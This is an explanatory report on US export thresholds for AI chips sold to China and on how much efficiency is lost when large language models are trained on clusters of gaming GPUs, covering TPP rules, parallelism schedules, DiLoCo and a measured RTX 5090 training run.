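# Building AI Clusters from Gaming GPUs and Other Chips Below US Export Thresholds

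## Export thresholds and the chips that fall below them

Since October 2022, the United States has required licenses to export the fastest artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The rules mainly limit the speed of each chip, and for most purposes they do not limit how many slower chips a buyer may order. A Chinese company that cannot buy the best chips may therefore try to reach the same total computing power with a larger number of weaker ones. It can use data-center chips that Nvidia, the leading maker, made less powerful for the Chinese market, or graphics cards designed for gaming and professional desktop computers.

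All of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. Engineers developed GPUs to draw images, but they are now the main chips for training AI models. Training takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions, which the software uses to repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Suppose a training run takes 10^25 operations. The H100, a server GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second at its peak, so it would need 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years. Ten thousand H100s would need less than twelve days at peak speed, but some weeks in practice because no real run keeps its chips at the peak. According to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), training the most advanced models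 typically takes tens of thousands of data-center GPUs.

Memory limits alone would force developers to use many chips. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, not counting the working data for training, while a gaming GPU holds 24 or 32 gigabytes. Developers therefore split the model, the training data or both across many GPUs. The GPUs then have to exchange results over the interconnect, the links that carry data between chips within a server and between servers.

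The total computing power available for a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, so a limit on chip speed leaves buyers free to use more chips. Price makes this more tempting. IAPS estimates that high-end gaming GPUs cost less than a tenth as much as data-center GPUs and offer about three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. Actual performance can be well below the theoretical figure, since a chip does no useful work while it waits for data from other chips.

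### How the rule measures a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the office of the US Department of Commerce that writes the export rules, measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because data sheets count this as two operations. In practice, one therefore multiplies the speed on the data sheet by the bit length. If a chip contains several processing units, one adds their values.

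The RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming GPU when the Bureau wrote the rule, performs 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 660.6 × 8, or about 5,285, which is above the limit of 4,800. The RTX 4090D, a version that Nvidia made for China, is below the limit, with a TPP of 4,707.

The formula includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers, usually about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. A count of operations alone would depend on which format the manufacturer advertised. A TPP of 4,800 corresponds to 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts. The formula excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers quote for sparse matrices, which contain many zeros that the chip can skip.

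Under the rule, the peak is also taken to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in its own literature. The RTX 4090D has 14,592 processing cores against 16,384 in the RTX 4090, and it is roughly 10 percent slower in AI work, but Nvidia never fully locked its clock speed. Owners can overclock it to the level of the RTX 4090, as Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20* (2024) points out, but its TPP on paper remains 4,707.

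The rule's other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters. A die is a single piece of silicon. Only dies with modern, non-planar transistors count, and memory chips beside the processor do not. The L4, a small data-center GPU, has a TPP of 1,936 and a die area of 294 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 6.6. The Bureau added this measure in 2023 to stop buyers from matching the power of a restricted chip with "a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". A small chip from a modern factory has a low TPP but a high density, so a density limit can restrict chips that a TPP limit would miss.

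### The thresholds and the data-center clause

The limits stand in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the government's catalog of items that may need an export license. The entry's code is its Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In the text of October 2023 it has two paragraphs:

- 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.
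- 3A090.b covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92.

These thresholds leave little room for a data-center chip. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 escapes only if its density is below 1.6, which would take more than 3,000 square millimeters of silicon. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs a density below 3.2, for which 750 square millimeters is enough. Nvidia took the second option with the H20, its main data-center chip for China after the 2023 rule. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, which implies a die of about 816 square millimeters. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives these figures along with those of two companion chips that are about as close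 to a threshold. The L20 has a density of 3.13 where the limit is 3.2, and the L2 has a TPP of 1,544 where the limit is 1,600.

Gaming and workstation GPUs face a much looser limit. Under the data-center clause in Note 2 to the entry, 3A090 does not apply to a chip with a TPP below 4,800, whatever its density, if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centers.

Nvidia's AD102 die, used in both the L20 and the RTX 4090 family, shows how much the clause exempts. The L20's figures imply a die area of about 610 square millimeters, which gives the RTX 4090D a density of about 7.7. That is above the 5.92 threshold, so the card would fall under 3A090.a without the clause. Because of the clause, Nvidia could offer the die to Chinese buyers at a TPP of 4,707 in a gaming card, but at only 1,912 in a data-center card. The L4 and the GeForce RTX 4070 Ti also share a die design. The L4's density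 puts it under 3A090.a, while the RTX 4070 Ti needs no license because it is a gaming card.

The Bureau said it included the clause because ordinary chips get faster every year, and it did not want the density limits to cover more and more of them. It asked the public how to draw the distinction more precisely. IAPS recommends keeping the distinction for now, arguing that nobody has proposed a technical definition that chip designers could not get around.

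Thea Rozman Kendler, then the assistant secretary of commerce responsible for export rules, said that an item might be "designed for data center use based on the technical characteristics", however its manufacturer markets it. Tom's Hardware took this to mean that an RTX 4070 Ti with a blower or a passive heatsink, which suit crowded servers, would count as a data-center board. But exporters apply this test to the card as it leaves for China, and IAPS cites news reports of Chinese workshops that refit gaming GPUs after they arrive, giving them more memory or a shape better suited to servers.

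The clause does not cover gaming GPUs above 4,800, so they fall under 3A090.a like any other fast chip. The Bureau nevertheless created an easier path for them, License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify the Bureau before the first shipment to China. The Bureau and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to review the notice, and if they raise no objection, the exporter may ship without a license. The exception also covers data-center chips under 3A090.b, but not data-center chips under 3A090.a, military users or uses, or sales that other end-user rules forbid. IAPS describes Chinese buyers' resulting legal access to high-end gaming GPUs as "partial, but not unfettered".

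### How the limits moved between 2022 and 2026

The first version, of October 7, 2022, counted both a chip's calculation speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but had slower links. A year later the Bureau said it had learned that some chips outside the control offered nearly comparable capability for training AI models. Its second version, published on October 25, 2023 and in force from November 17, dropped the link-speed criterion and added performance density, according to Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules, Export Controls For Advanced Computing* (2023). Because link speed no longer counted, the H800 now needed a license.

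On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to export the H20 to China, according to the company's quarterly results (NVIDIA, 2025). Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments and could not ship a further $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported that the requirement also covered Hong Kong and Macau, and that the stated reason was the risk of the chip ending up in a supercomputer in China. The H20 was still below every threshold in 3A090, but the government imposed the requirement by notifying Nvidia directly, so a chip below the published thresholds may not stay available.

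In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on chip exports to China, which had been to review license applications under a presumption of denial. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data passes between the processor and its memory. The rule gives as examples Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, and the MI325X from Nvidia's competitor AMD.

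Case-by-case review does not guarantee a license, and it comes with several conditions. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the Chinese recipient must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so a shipment from a third country still faces a presumption of denial. On a plain reading, the volume condition also excludes a chip that Nvidia made only for China, such as the H800, because with no American sales the limit would be zero. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026) explains that the US government had announced the sales as part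 of an arrangement under which it would receive a 25 percent payment.

This change left the 2023 thresholds in place. A chip below them needs no license under 3A090 unless the Bureau has singled it out. A chip above them needs a license or an exception, and since January 2026 the Bureau has been more willing to consider license applications. Some details of the text have also changed. For instance, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) revised the wording of 3A090.a and added a note to it.

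### The chips

The table lists the chips that matter most for clusters in China. NVLink is Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs in a server. PCIe is the general-purpose slot that connects any card to the rest of a computer. The figures for the H20, the L4 and the two RTX 4090 cards come from Tom's Hardware where it gives them, and the others come from Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect | US legal status for China |
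|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s | Needs a license; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | NVLink, 400 GB/s | Permitted until autumn 2023; has needed a license since |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s | Below the thresholds, but has needed a license since April 2025 |
| L4 | 1,936 | 24 GB | 300 GB/s | PCIe, 64 GB/s | Needs a license because of its density |
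| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | PCIe, 64 GB/s | Needs a license or exception NAC |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | PCIe, 64 GB/s | Permitted under the data-center clause |
| RTX 5090 | about 6,700 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | PCIe, 128 GB/s | Needs a license or exception NAC |
| RTX 5090D V2 | about 4,750 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s | PCIe, 128 GB/s | Permitted by the US; Chinese customs has refused it since May 2026 |
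| RTX Pro 6000D | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | PCIe | China-specific version; status depends on TPP and on whether it counts as a data-center product |

The H100's TPP value agrees with a calculation based on a later rule. In November 2026 the Bureau set a limit of 12,000,000 on the aggregate TPP that foreign data centers may offer to Chinese companies without a license. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this limit with about 750 H100s, or 16,000 TPP each.

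By TPP alone, one H100 equals 3.4 RTX 4090Ds or 6.7 H20s, but the chips rank differently in the other columns. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP, yet it has more memory, faster memory and equally fast links, because the 2023 thresholds count none of these. The RTX 4090D has twice the H20's TPP but a quarter of its memory and memory bandwidth, and its connection to other chips is about fourteen times slower. Buyers limited to permitted chips therefore choose between different weaknesses, and TPP measures only the lack of computing power.

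The RTX 5090D V2 suggests that US regulators' attention has shifted in the same direction. Nvidia first offered China the RTX 5090D, which had less AI performance than the RTX 5090 but kept most of its other specifications. *Second best not good enough, says China* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Nvidia then cut the memory from 32 to 24 gigabytes for the V2 to comply with US export controls. The 2023 thresholds would not have required this cut, so the government probably began considering memory bandwidth in 2025, when it required a license for H20 exports.

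The export limits that apply to the RTX Pro 6000D, a cut-down workstation GPU, can't be determined from its name. It only needs to stay below a TPP of 4,800 if it counts as a workstation product, but if it counts as a data-center product, it must also meet the density limits, which is much harder.

### Permitted, licensable and smuggled chips

Reports about Chinese clusters often confuse three groups of chips. Anyone may export permitted chips, such as the RTX 4090D, to an ordinary Chinese customer without asking the Bureau for approval. This permission comes only from US export law. Nvidia's driver license still forbids the use of its gaming GPUs in data centers, and China may refuse the import, as it did with the RTX 5090D V2. Other chips need a license or an exception, and can be sold lawfully if the Bureau agrees. Smuggled chips are those that needed such approval and went to China without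 it.

The legality of an export depends on both its date and the chip model. A company that bought H800s in early 2023 or H20s in 2024 broke no US rule, and later changes did not require it to return them. But it could not lawfully order the same chips for a cluster today without a license.

Two criminal cases illustrate the third situation. In 2025 US prosecutors charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, with exporting GPUs to China without the required licenses from October 2022 to July 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* (2025). The BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China* (2025) reports, citing court documents, that a December 2024 shipment contained both H100s and GeForce RTX 4090s. In another case, the alleged conspirators got 400 A100s, an older data-center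 GPU, into China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped their attempts to send H100s and H200s, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. These are all allegations, but they show that prosecutors treat the RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, as a chip that needs a license for export to China.

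The RTX 5090 exceeds the TPP limit of 4,800, although some press reports call it compliant. The rule lists thresholds and no products, so the card's status has to be calculated from its speed. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second, a figure that assumes sparse matrices. Halving it for dense matrices and multiplying by four, the bit length, gives a TPP of about 6,700, which is 40 percent above the limit. The card therefore falls under 3A090.a and outside the data-center clause.

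Nvidia's own statements support this. TweakTown's *US restricting sales of NVIDIA's flagship GeForce RTX 4090 into China* quotes an October 2023 filing in which the company listed the RTX 4090, a slower card than the RTX 5090, among the products that had come under the licensing requirement, and said the requirement would also cover future chips in the same class. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* reports that Nvidia announced the RTX 5090D for China alongside the RTX 5090, with AI performance reduced to meet the US rules. Nvidia would have had no reason to do this if it could export the full card freely. The licensing requirement is still in force. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) tells exporters to keep seeking licenses for advanced computing items for companies headquartered in China, unless a license exception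 is available.

The NAC exception may be one source of the confusion, because an exporter can notify the Bureau of a sale of RTX 5090s and, if no agency objects, ship them lawfully. Reporters may also have mixed up the card with one of its China-specific versions. Finding RTX 5090s in a Chinese server room does not by itself show whether they arrived under an exception, arrived under a license, or were smuggled.

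## What theory says is lost when training is spread over weaker chips

A buyer who has enough chips still has to make them train one model together. A few formulas roughly estimate how much speed the cluster loses while its chips wait for each other.

In each training step, the chips process a batch of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A forward pass runs the tokens through the model's layers to produce predictions. A backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse, using the errors in those predictions to compute the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that indicates how to change it. The optimizer uses the gradient to update the parameters, and the next step starts from the new values.

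For each token, the forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass takes twice as many. That makes six operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) derives this by counting only the matrix multiplications in the layers, which make up the great majority of the computation.

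Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1,000 RTX 5090s would take about 35 days if the cards never had to wait. This estimate assumes 1.4 trillion training tokens, from a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, and a sustained rate of 192 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) per card. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured that rate on RTX 5090s with a much smaller model. Each training step uses 4.2 million tokens, in 1,025 sequences of 4,096 tokens, and takes about 1.76 × 10^18 operations, or about 9 seconds of computing on the thousand cards.

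### Memory forces the division

Training a model takes far more memory than the finished model occupies. The usual method uses 16 bytes per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the parameter, and eight for two running averages that the optimizer keeps. The example therefore needs 1.12 terabytes, which requires 35 cards with 32 gigabytes each or 8 data-center chips with 141 gigabytes each, such as the H200. Neither count includes memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that a chip stores for the backward pass.

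Eight H200s fit in one server, all connected by NVLink. Thirty-five gaming cards fill more than four servers and communicate over much slower links. The three main ways to divide the work among them differ greatly in how much data the chips exchange.

### Data, tensor and pipeline parallelism

In data parallelism, every chip or group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. Before the optimizer can update the parameters, the copies have to add up their gradients in an all-reduce, an exchange after which every participant holds the total. To add up one number across N chips, at least N − 1 messages must pass before any chip can know the total, and the other N − 1 chips then each need a message with the result. This comes to nearly two messages per chip, however many chips take part:

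all-reduce time ≈ 2 × data size / bandwidth

At two bytes per number, the example model's gradient takes up 140 gigabytes. Luo and colleagues reached an all-reduce rate of about 20 GB/s across 24 RTX 5090s. At that rate, exchanging the gradient takes 14 seconds, 1.5 times as long as the computing. The case is hypothetical, since no card could hold the whole model, but it shows why clusters of gaming cards cannot use the simplest method unchanged. However, the exchange happens only once per step, and software can overlap part of it with the backward pass.

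Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer, so that several chips share every multiplication. They must then add their partial results before the next operation can begin. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, count four all-reduces per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. For each layer, a chip exchanges

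8 × b × s × h × (t − 1) / t

numbers, where b is the number of sequences processed together, s their length in tokens, h the width of the model and t the number of chips that share a layer. Give the example model 80 layers and a width of 8,192, a usual shape at this size. If eight cards share every layer, each exchanges about 38 gigabytes for a single sequence. The eight cards need 1.1 seconds to compute that sequence. At 27 GB/s, which Luo and colleagues measured among the eight cards of one server, the exchange takes 1.4 seconds, and little of it can overlap with computing because the next multiplication needs the sum. NVLink in an H100 server would carry the same traffic in less than a tenth of a second.

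Tensor parallelism suffers most on slow links, because it sends large amounts of data at every layer and the chips can do little else during the transfer. Narayanan and colleagues advise using it only within a server, even with Nvidia's data-center chips. Luo and colleagues avoided it altogether on their gaming cards.

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a block of consecutive layers. Each chip sends its neighbor only the activations at the boundary between their blocks, which amount to b × s × h numbers. For one sequence in the example, this is 67 megabytes forward and the same amount back, less than a hundredth of the tensor-parallel traffic. The drawback is that chips sit idle part of the time.

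### Idle time in a pipeline

If a whole batch went through the pipeline in one piece, only one stage would be working at any moment. Developers therefore cut the batch into micro-batches that follow one another. With p stages and m micro-batches, the last stage waits p − 1 turns for the first micro-batch to arrive and then works for m turns. The backward pass mirrors this, so every stage has the same idle share:

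idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

*GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) introduced this way of training and tested it on a server without NVLink. With 32 micro-batches, a language model trained 3.3 times as fast with eight stages as with two. The formula alone gives 3.4, so the slow links barely reduced the speedup.

Dividing the 70-billion-parameter model into 40 stages puts 28 gigabytes on each card, which leaves 4 for activations, and the thousand cards form 25 identical pipelines. Each card exchanges the gradient for only a fortieth of the model, which takes 0.35 seconds at 20 GB/s, though it could take just over a second if all eight cards in a server use their shared 400-gigabit network adapter at once. Either way, the bandwidth problem is nearly gone. But each pipeline receives only 41 sequences per step, so the idle share is 39/80, or 49 percent. A step takes about 18 seconds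 and the run takes 71 days.

Shortening the pipelines does little by itself to reduce idle time. For a fixed number of cards, shorter pipelines mean more pipelines, and each receives fewer micro-batches. Narayanan and colleagues express the ratio of idle to working time as (n − d)/b′, for n chips in d pipelines and b′ micro-batches in the whole batch. The example has about as many cards as sequences, so the ratio stays close to one unless the pipelines have only a few stages. Adding cards raises the ratio. With 5,000 cards in 40-stage pipelines, each pipeline would receive 8 sequences and be idle 83 percent of the time, and five times the hardware would train the model only about 1.6 times as fast.

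This loss is a direct result of using weak chips. According to Luo and colleagues' table of specifications, about 212 H200s match the peak 16-bit speed of 1,000 RTX 5090s, and the same batch would give each H200 nearly five sequences. Runs with short pipelines and many micro-batches lose very little. For example, *GLM-130B* (2022) reports 8 stages, 176 micro-batches and a calculated idle share of 3.8 percent.

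### What schedules, sharding and larger batches recover

Narayanan and colleagues reduce the idle time by interleaving, which gives each chip v separate groups of layers instead of one block. Each micro-batch then passes through the pipeline v times, and each pass is shorter. The idle share falls to (p − 1)/(vm + p − 1), but the pipeline traffic rises v-fold. With 80 layers on 40 stages, v can be at most 2. The schedule also requires the number of micro-batches to be a multiple of 40, so the developer drops one micro-batch to reach 40, and the idle share becomes 33 percent.

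A newer schedule, introduced in *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (2024), can in principle remove the idle time entirely. The backward pass computes one gradient for the activations, which the previous stage needs to continue, and another for the parameters, which can be computed later. A chip can fill its idle time with the second calculation. The paper explains that memory limits this approach, because the first stage cannot begin its backward work until the first micro-batch has traveled to the end of the pipeline and back. Until then it can only start further micro-batches, and it must keep the activations of each one in memory. If the forward calculation and the two backward calculations take equally long, the first stage of a p-stage pipeline must hold activations for 2p − 1 micro-batches to avoid idle time, or 79 for 40 stages.

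The extra memory is too much for a card with 4 gigabytes left, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider it negligible in large clusters where memory is abundant. Even if the card stores only the input to its block of layers, 79 sequences take up 5.3 gigabytes. Storing only the input also means recomputing the other activations in the backward pass, which raises the work from six operations per parameter and token to eight, by Narayanan and colleagues' count.

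Sharding directly reduces the memory shortage. Of the 16 bytes per parameter, 12 are used only by the optimizer, and all 25 pipelines store identical copies of them. With sharding, each pipeline can instead store a different part of this optimizer data, update only the corresponding parameters and send the new values to the others. Schultheis and Alistarh (2025) point out in *LLMQ* that this requires no more communication than an ordinary all-reduce, because the update can take place between the all-reduce's two halves.

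If the optimizer data is sharded, 20 stages are enough. Each card then holds about 15 gigabytes before activations, which leaves room to interleave four groups of layers. Each of the fifty pipelines receives 20 micro-batches, and the idle share drops to 19 percent, or to 11 percent if the developer can also double the batch. The table shows the effect on the whole run. It leaves out recomputation and pipeline traffic, and assumes that the gradient exchange runs at 20 GB/s and does not overlap with computing.

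| Arrangement of 1,000 cards | Idle share | Gradient exchange per step | Days for 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing alone | none | none | 35 |
| Undivided model (would not fit) | none | 14 s | 89 |
| 40 stages, simple schedule | 49% | 0.35 s | 71 |
| 40 stages, interleaved twice | 33% | 0.35 s | 54 |
| 20 stages, sharded optimizer, interleaved four times | 19% | 0.7 s | 47 |
| The same with twice the batch | 11% | 0.7 s | 41 |

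Developers can also shard the parameters and gradients, which makes a pipeline unnecessary. Each card then fetches every layer from the other cards as needed. In the example, a card would collect the parameters twice per step and distribute its gradient once, moving 420 gigabytes in all. At 20 GB/s, this transfer takes 21 seconds, while the computing takes 9. Narayanan and colleagues found that the method scaled poorly even on A100 servers with eight fast network adapters each. For a 175-billion-parameter model with a fixed batch size, quadrupling the chips from 384 to 1,536 cut the speed per chip from 144 to 44 TFLOP/s. When they combined all three kinds of parallelism instead, the speed per chip fell only from 153 to 141 TFLOP/s.

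### The limit on batch size

A developer could keep enlarging the batch to give every pipeline more micro-batches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends about ten micro-batches for each stage after the first to keep the idle share of a simple pipeline below 10 percent. In the 40-stage example, this would mean about 40 million tokens per step.

A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond some size the extra accuracy hardly improves the model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximation in which the progress from one step is proportional to

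1 / (1 + b_noise / b)

where b is the batch size and b_noise is the critical batch size. At the critical size, a step achieves half of the greatest possible progress. Doubling the batch from there raises this to two thirds, so twice the computing buys only a third more progress per step. A busier pipeline may then train the model no sooner.

The critical batch size grows during training and is larger for better models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conjecture that it grows with the sixth root of training compute. If so, a run with 64 times the compute could use a batch only twice as large, but would need 64 times as many chips to finish in the same time. In their model, data-center chips also face this limit, and three-month runs on H100-class hardware begin to lose much efficiency above about 10^28 operations. A cluster that needs nearly five times as many chips for the same speed has fewer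 tokens per chip at any given batch size, so it should begin to lose efficiency at a smaller scale.

### Power, servers, ports and failures

The thousand RTX 5090s draw up to 575 kilowatts, compared with 148 kilowatts for the 212 H200s with the same peak speed. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference costs about $1,000 a day, which is small compared with the price of the hardware. Finding a site with enough power gets harder as clusters grow. Matching 100,000 H200s would take about 472,000 gaming cards, which would need 272 megawatts for the cards alone, compared with 70 megawatts for the H200s.

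At eight chips per server, the thousand cards also need 125 servers, while the H200s need 27. Each server needs its own processors, memory, power supplies and network equipment. Luo and colleagues saved on the network by having eight cards share one 400-gigabit adapter. The A100 servers of Narayanan and colleagues each had eight 200-gigabit adapters, which gave them four times the bandwidth per server. With one adapter per chip, the gaming cluster would need 1,000 adapters, compared with 212 for the H200 cluster, and more switches to connect them.

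A cluster with more cards also has more frequent failures. Suppose, for illustration, that a card of either type fails once in five years on average. A cluster of 1,000 cards then has a failure every 44 hours, and one of 212 every eight or nine days. With 50,000 cards, the interval is less than an hour. In an ordinary run, one failed card stops all the others until the operators replace it and reload a saved copy of the model. Operators can reduce the lost time by saving copies often and keeping spare servers ready, but both take up some of the cluster's capacity. The example assumes equal failure rates, but gaming cards may be less reliable under constant load.

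### Low-communication training

Another family of methods works around slow links between groups of chips by having the groups communicate less often. The best known is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), proposed in 2023. Each group trains its own full copy of the model for H steps, then calculates how much each parameter has changed from the last shared version. The groups average these changes through an all-reduce, and a second, outer optimizer uses the average to update the shared version. All the groups then continue training from that version.

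If H is 100, the groups exchange data every 100 steps, whereas in ordinary data parallelism they do so at every step. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated this for a 405-billion-parameter model in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. To keep the chips computing half the time, data parallelism needed 126.5 gigabits per second between groups. DiLoCo needed 19.3 with an exchange every 10 steps and 2.0 with one every 100.

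In DiLoCo, the groups' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. Charles and colleagues measured this by training models of 35 million to 10 billion parameters with data parallelism and with DiLoCo, whose groups exchanged updates every 30 steps. They compared the loss, a measure of prediction error, after the same number of training tokens. With eight groups, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9 percent higher than data parallelism's at 35 million parameters but only 1.1 percent higher at 2.4 billion. At 10 billion, it was 0.29 percent higher with four groups and 0.19 percent lower with two.

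These percentages understate how much compute is wasted, because loss falls slowly as models grow. On the paper's fitted curve, a loss 1.1 percent higher corresponds to a model about 11 percent smaller, which would have taken about a fifth less compute to train. A loss 0.29 percent higher corresponds to about 6 percent less compute. A single group with the outer optimizer did just as well as two groups, so the better result with two groups does not show that infrequent communication helps, and a developer with fast links could get the same benefit.

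DiLoCo would do little directly for the thousand-card example, because the gradient exchange already takes only a small part of each step. Every group still has to hold the whole model, so it still needs a long pipeline with its idle time. The method can help indirectly because it tolerates larger batches. Charles and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that the best batch size for a 10-billion-parameter model is more than four times as large under DiLoCo with four groups as under data parallelism.

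A buyer of weak chips would mainly use less frequent synchronization to join clusters in different buildings or cities. If a thousand cards were split between two sites with a 10-gigabit connection, exchanging the 140-gigabyte gradient would take nearly two minutes. Doing this at every step would make training impractically slow, but doing it every 100 steps would add an average of about one second per step. The buyer could therefore use several smaller sites if no single one had enough power.

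Larger runs have since tested training over slow links. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over ordinary internet connections, and reports results competitive with models from centralized clusters. An earlier internet run, INTELLECT-1, produced a 10-billion-parameter model. Covenant-72B's comparison with centralized models uses a handful of standard benchmarks and models with different training data, so it cannot isolate the penalty as Charles and colleagues' paired runs do, though those runs stop at 10 billion parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), from Google researchers, adapts the approach to keep training through failures.

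### Efficiency in practice

The formulas give the loss for a chosen arrangement, but they don't show how efficient a skilled team will make its cluster. The inputs are also uncertain. The 192 TFLOP/s in the example is already reduced by some waiting, so adding the full idle time counts part of the loss twice. On the other hand, that rate came from a 2-billion-parameter model that used fast 8-bit arithmetic for most of its work. A 70-billion-parameter model has larger matrices, which chips process more efficiently, but it leaves less memory for the activations.

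Engineering choices can change training speed by about a factor of two on the same chips. Narayanan and colleagues found that a poor combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed even with fast links between servers. Schultheis and Alistarh trained a 14-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090s in one server. They raised the speed from 4,300 to 7,800 tokens per second by replacing Nvidia's standard communication library with their own code, which made better use of the PCIe connection. The run then reached 54 percent of the cards' peak speed, a measure called model FLOPs utilization (MFU), which is about as good as the 52 percent Narayanan and colleagues reached on 3,072 A100s. But a run on one server avoids the network between servers, which causes much of the difficulty.

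Drawing on a literature review and interviews with experts in distributed computing, IAPS estimated that data-center GPUs were about three times as fast as gaming GPUs for training large models in 2025 and would be about five times as fast by 2035. It judged that the practical obstacles to using gaming GPUs could be managed with substantial engineering effort. The estimate depends on how well that engineering would work, which can only be determined through actual training runs.

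## Measured training runs on gaming GPUs

In August 2026, Luo and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing published a detailed account of training a language model, Puro-2B, from scratch on RTX 5090s. The model is small, with about 2 billion parameters, but the team trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. They released the code, data and weights, so others can check the results or repeat the run.

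Training took 17.6 days and 22,514 GPU-hours (the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they ran). In the first phase, 24 cards in three servers processed 439 billion tokens in 10.4 days. Yanfu Investments helped enlarge the cluster, and in the second phase 96 cards processed another 960 billion tokens in 7.2 days. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the whole run took about 1.7 × 10^22 operations. The team puts the run's cost at about $6,900.

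Puro-2B is a respectable small model by 2024 standards. It averaged 57.8 percent on 15 tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge. Two models of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged 55.1 and 60.7 percent on the same tests. Alibaba's later Qwen3-1.7B, whose design Puro-2B largely copies, averaged 65.3 percent. Luo and colleagues did not check all their training data for overlap with the test questions, so Puro-2B's scores may be somewhat too high.

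### Dividing the work among 96 cards

The team combined data parallelism with short pipelines. They trained 12 copies of the model on two cards each in the first phase, and 24 copies on four cards each in the second. The cards in each pipeline sat close together in one server, so activations traveled over PCIe, and the network between servers carried mainly gradients and updated parameters. The team had also removed software limits that Nvidia places on direct transfers between gaming cards.

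The stages of a pipeline should take the same amount of time, because the slowest one holds up the rest. Puro-2B's output layer, which scores every token in its large vocabulary, takes as much computing as several ordinary layers. In the second phase, the first three cards of each pipeline therefore held nine ordinary layers each, and the last held one ordinary layer and the output layer.

The training run used 8-bit numbers for 72 percent of its arithmetic. In a test on a slightly smaller model, this made training 1.36 times as fast as with 16-bit arithmetic, and making up for the lost accuracy took about 2 percent more computing. Luo and colleagues estimate that the same result would have taken about 30,300 GPU-hours in 16 bits.

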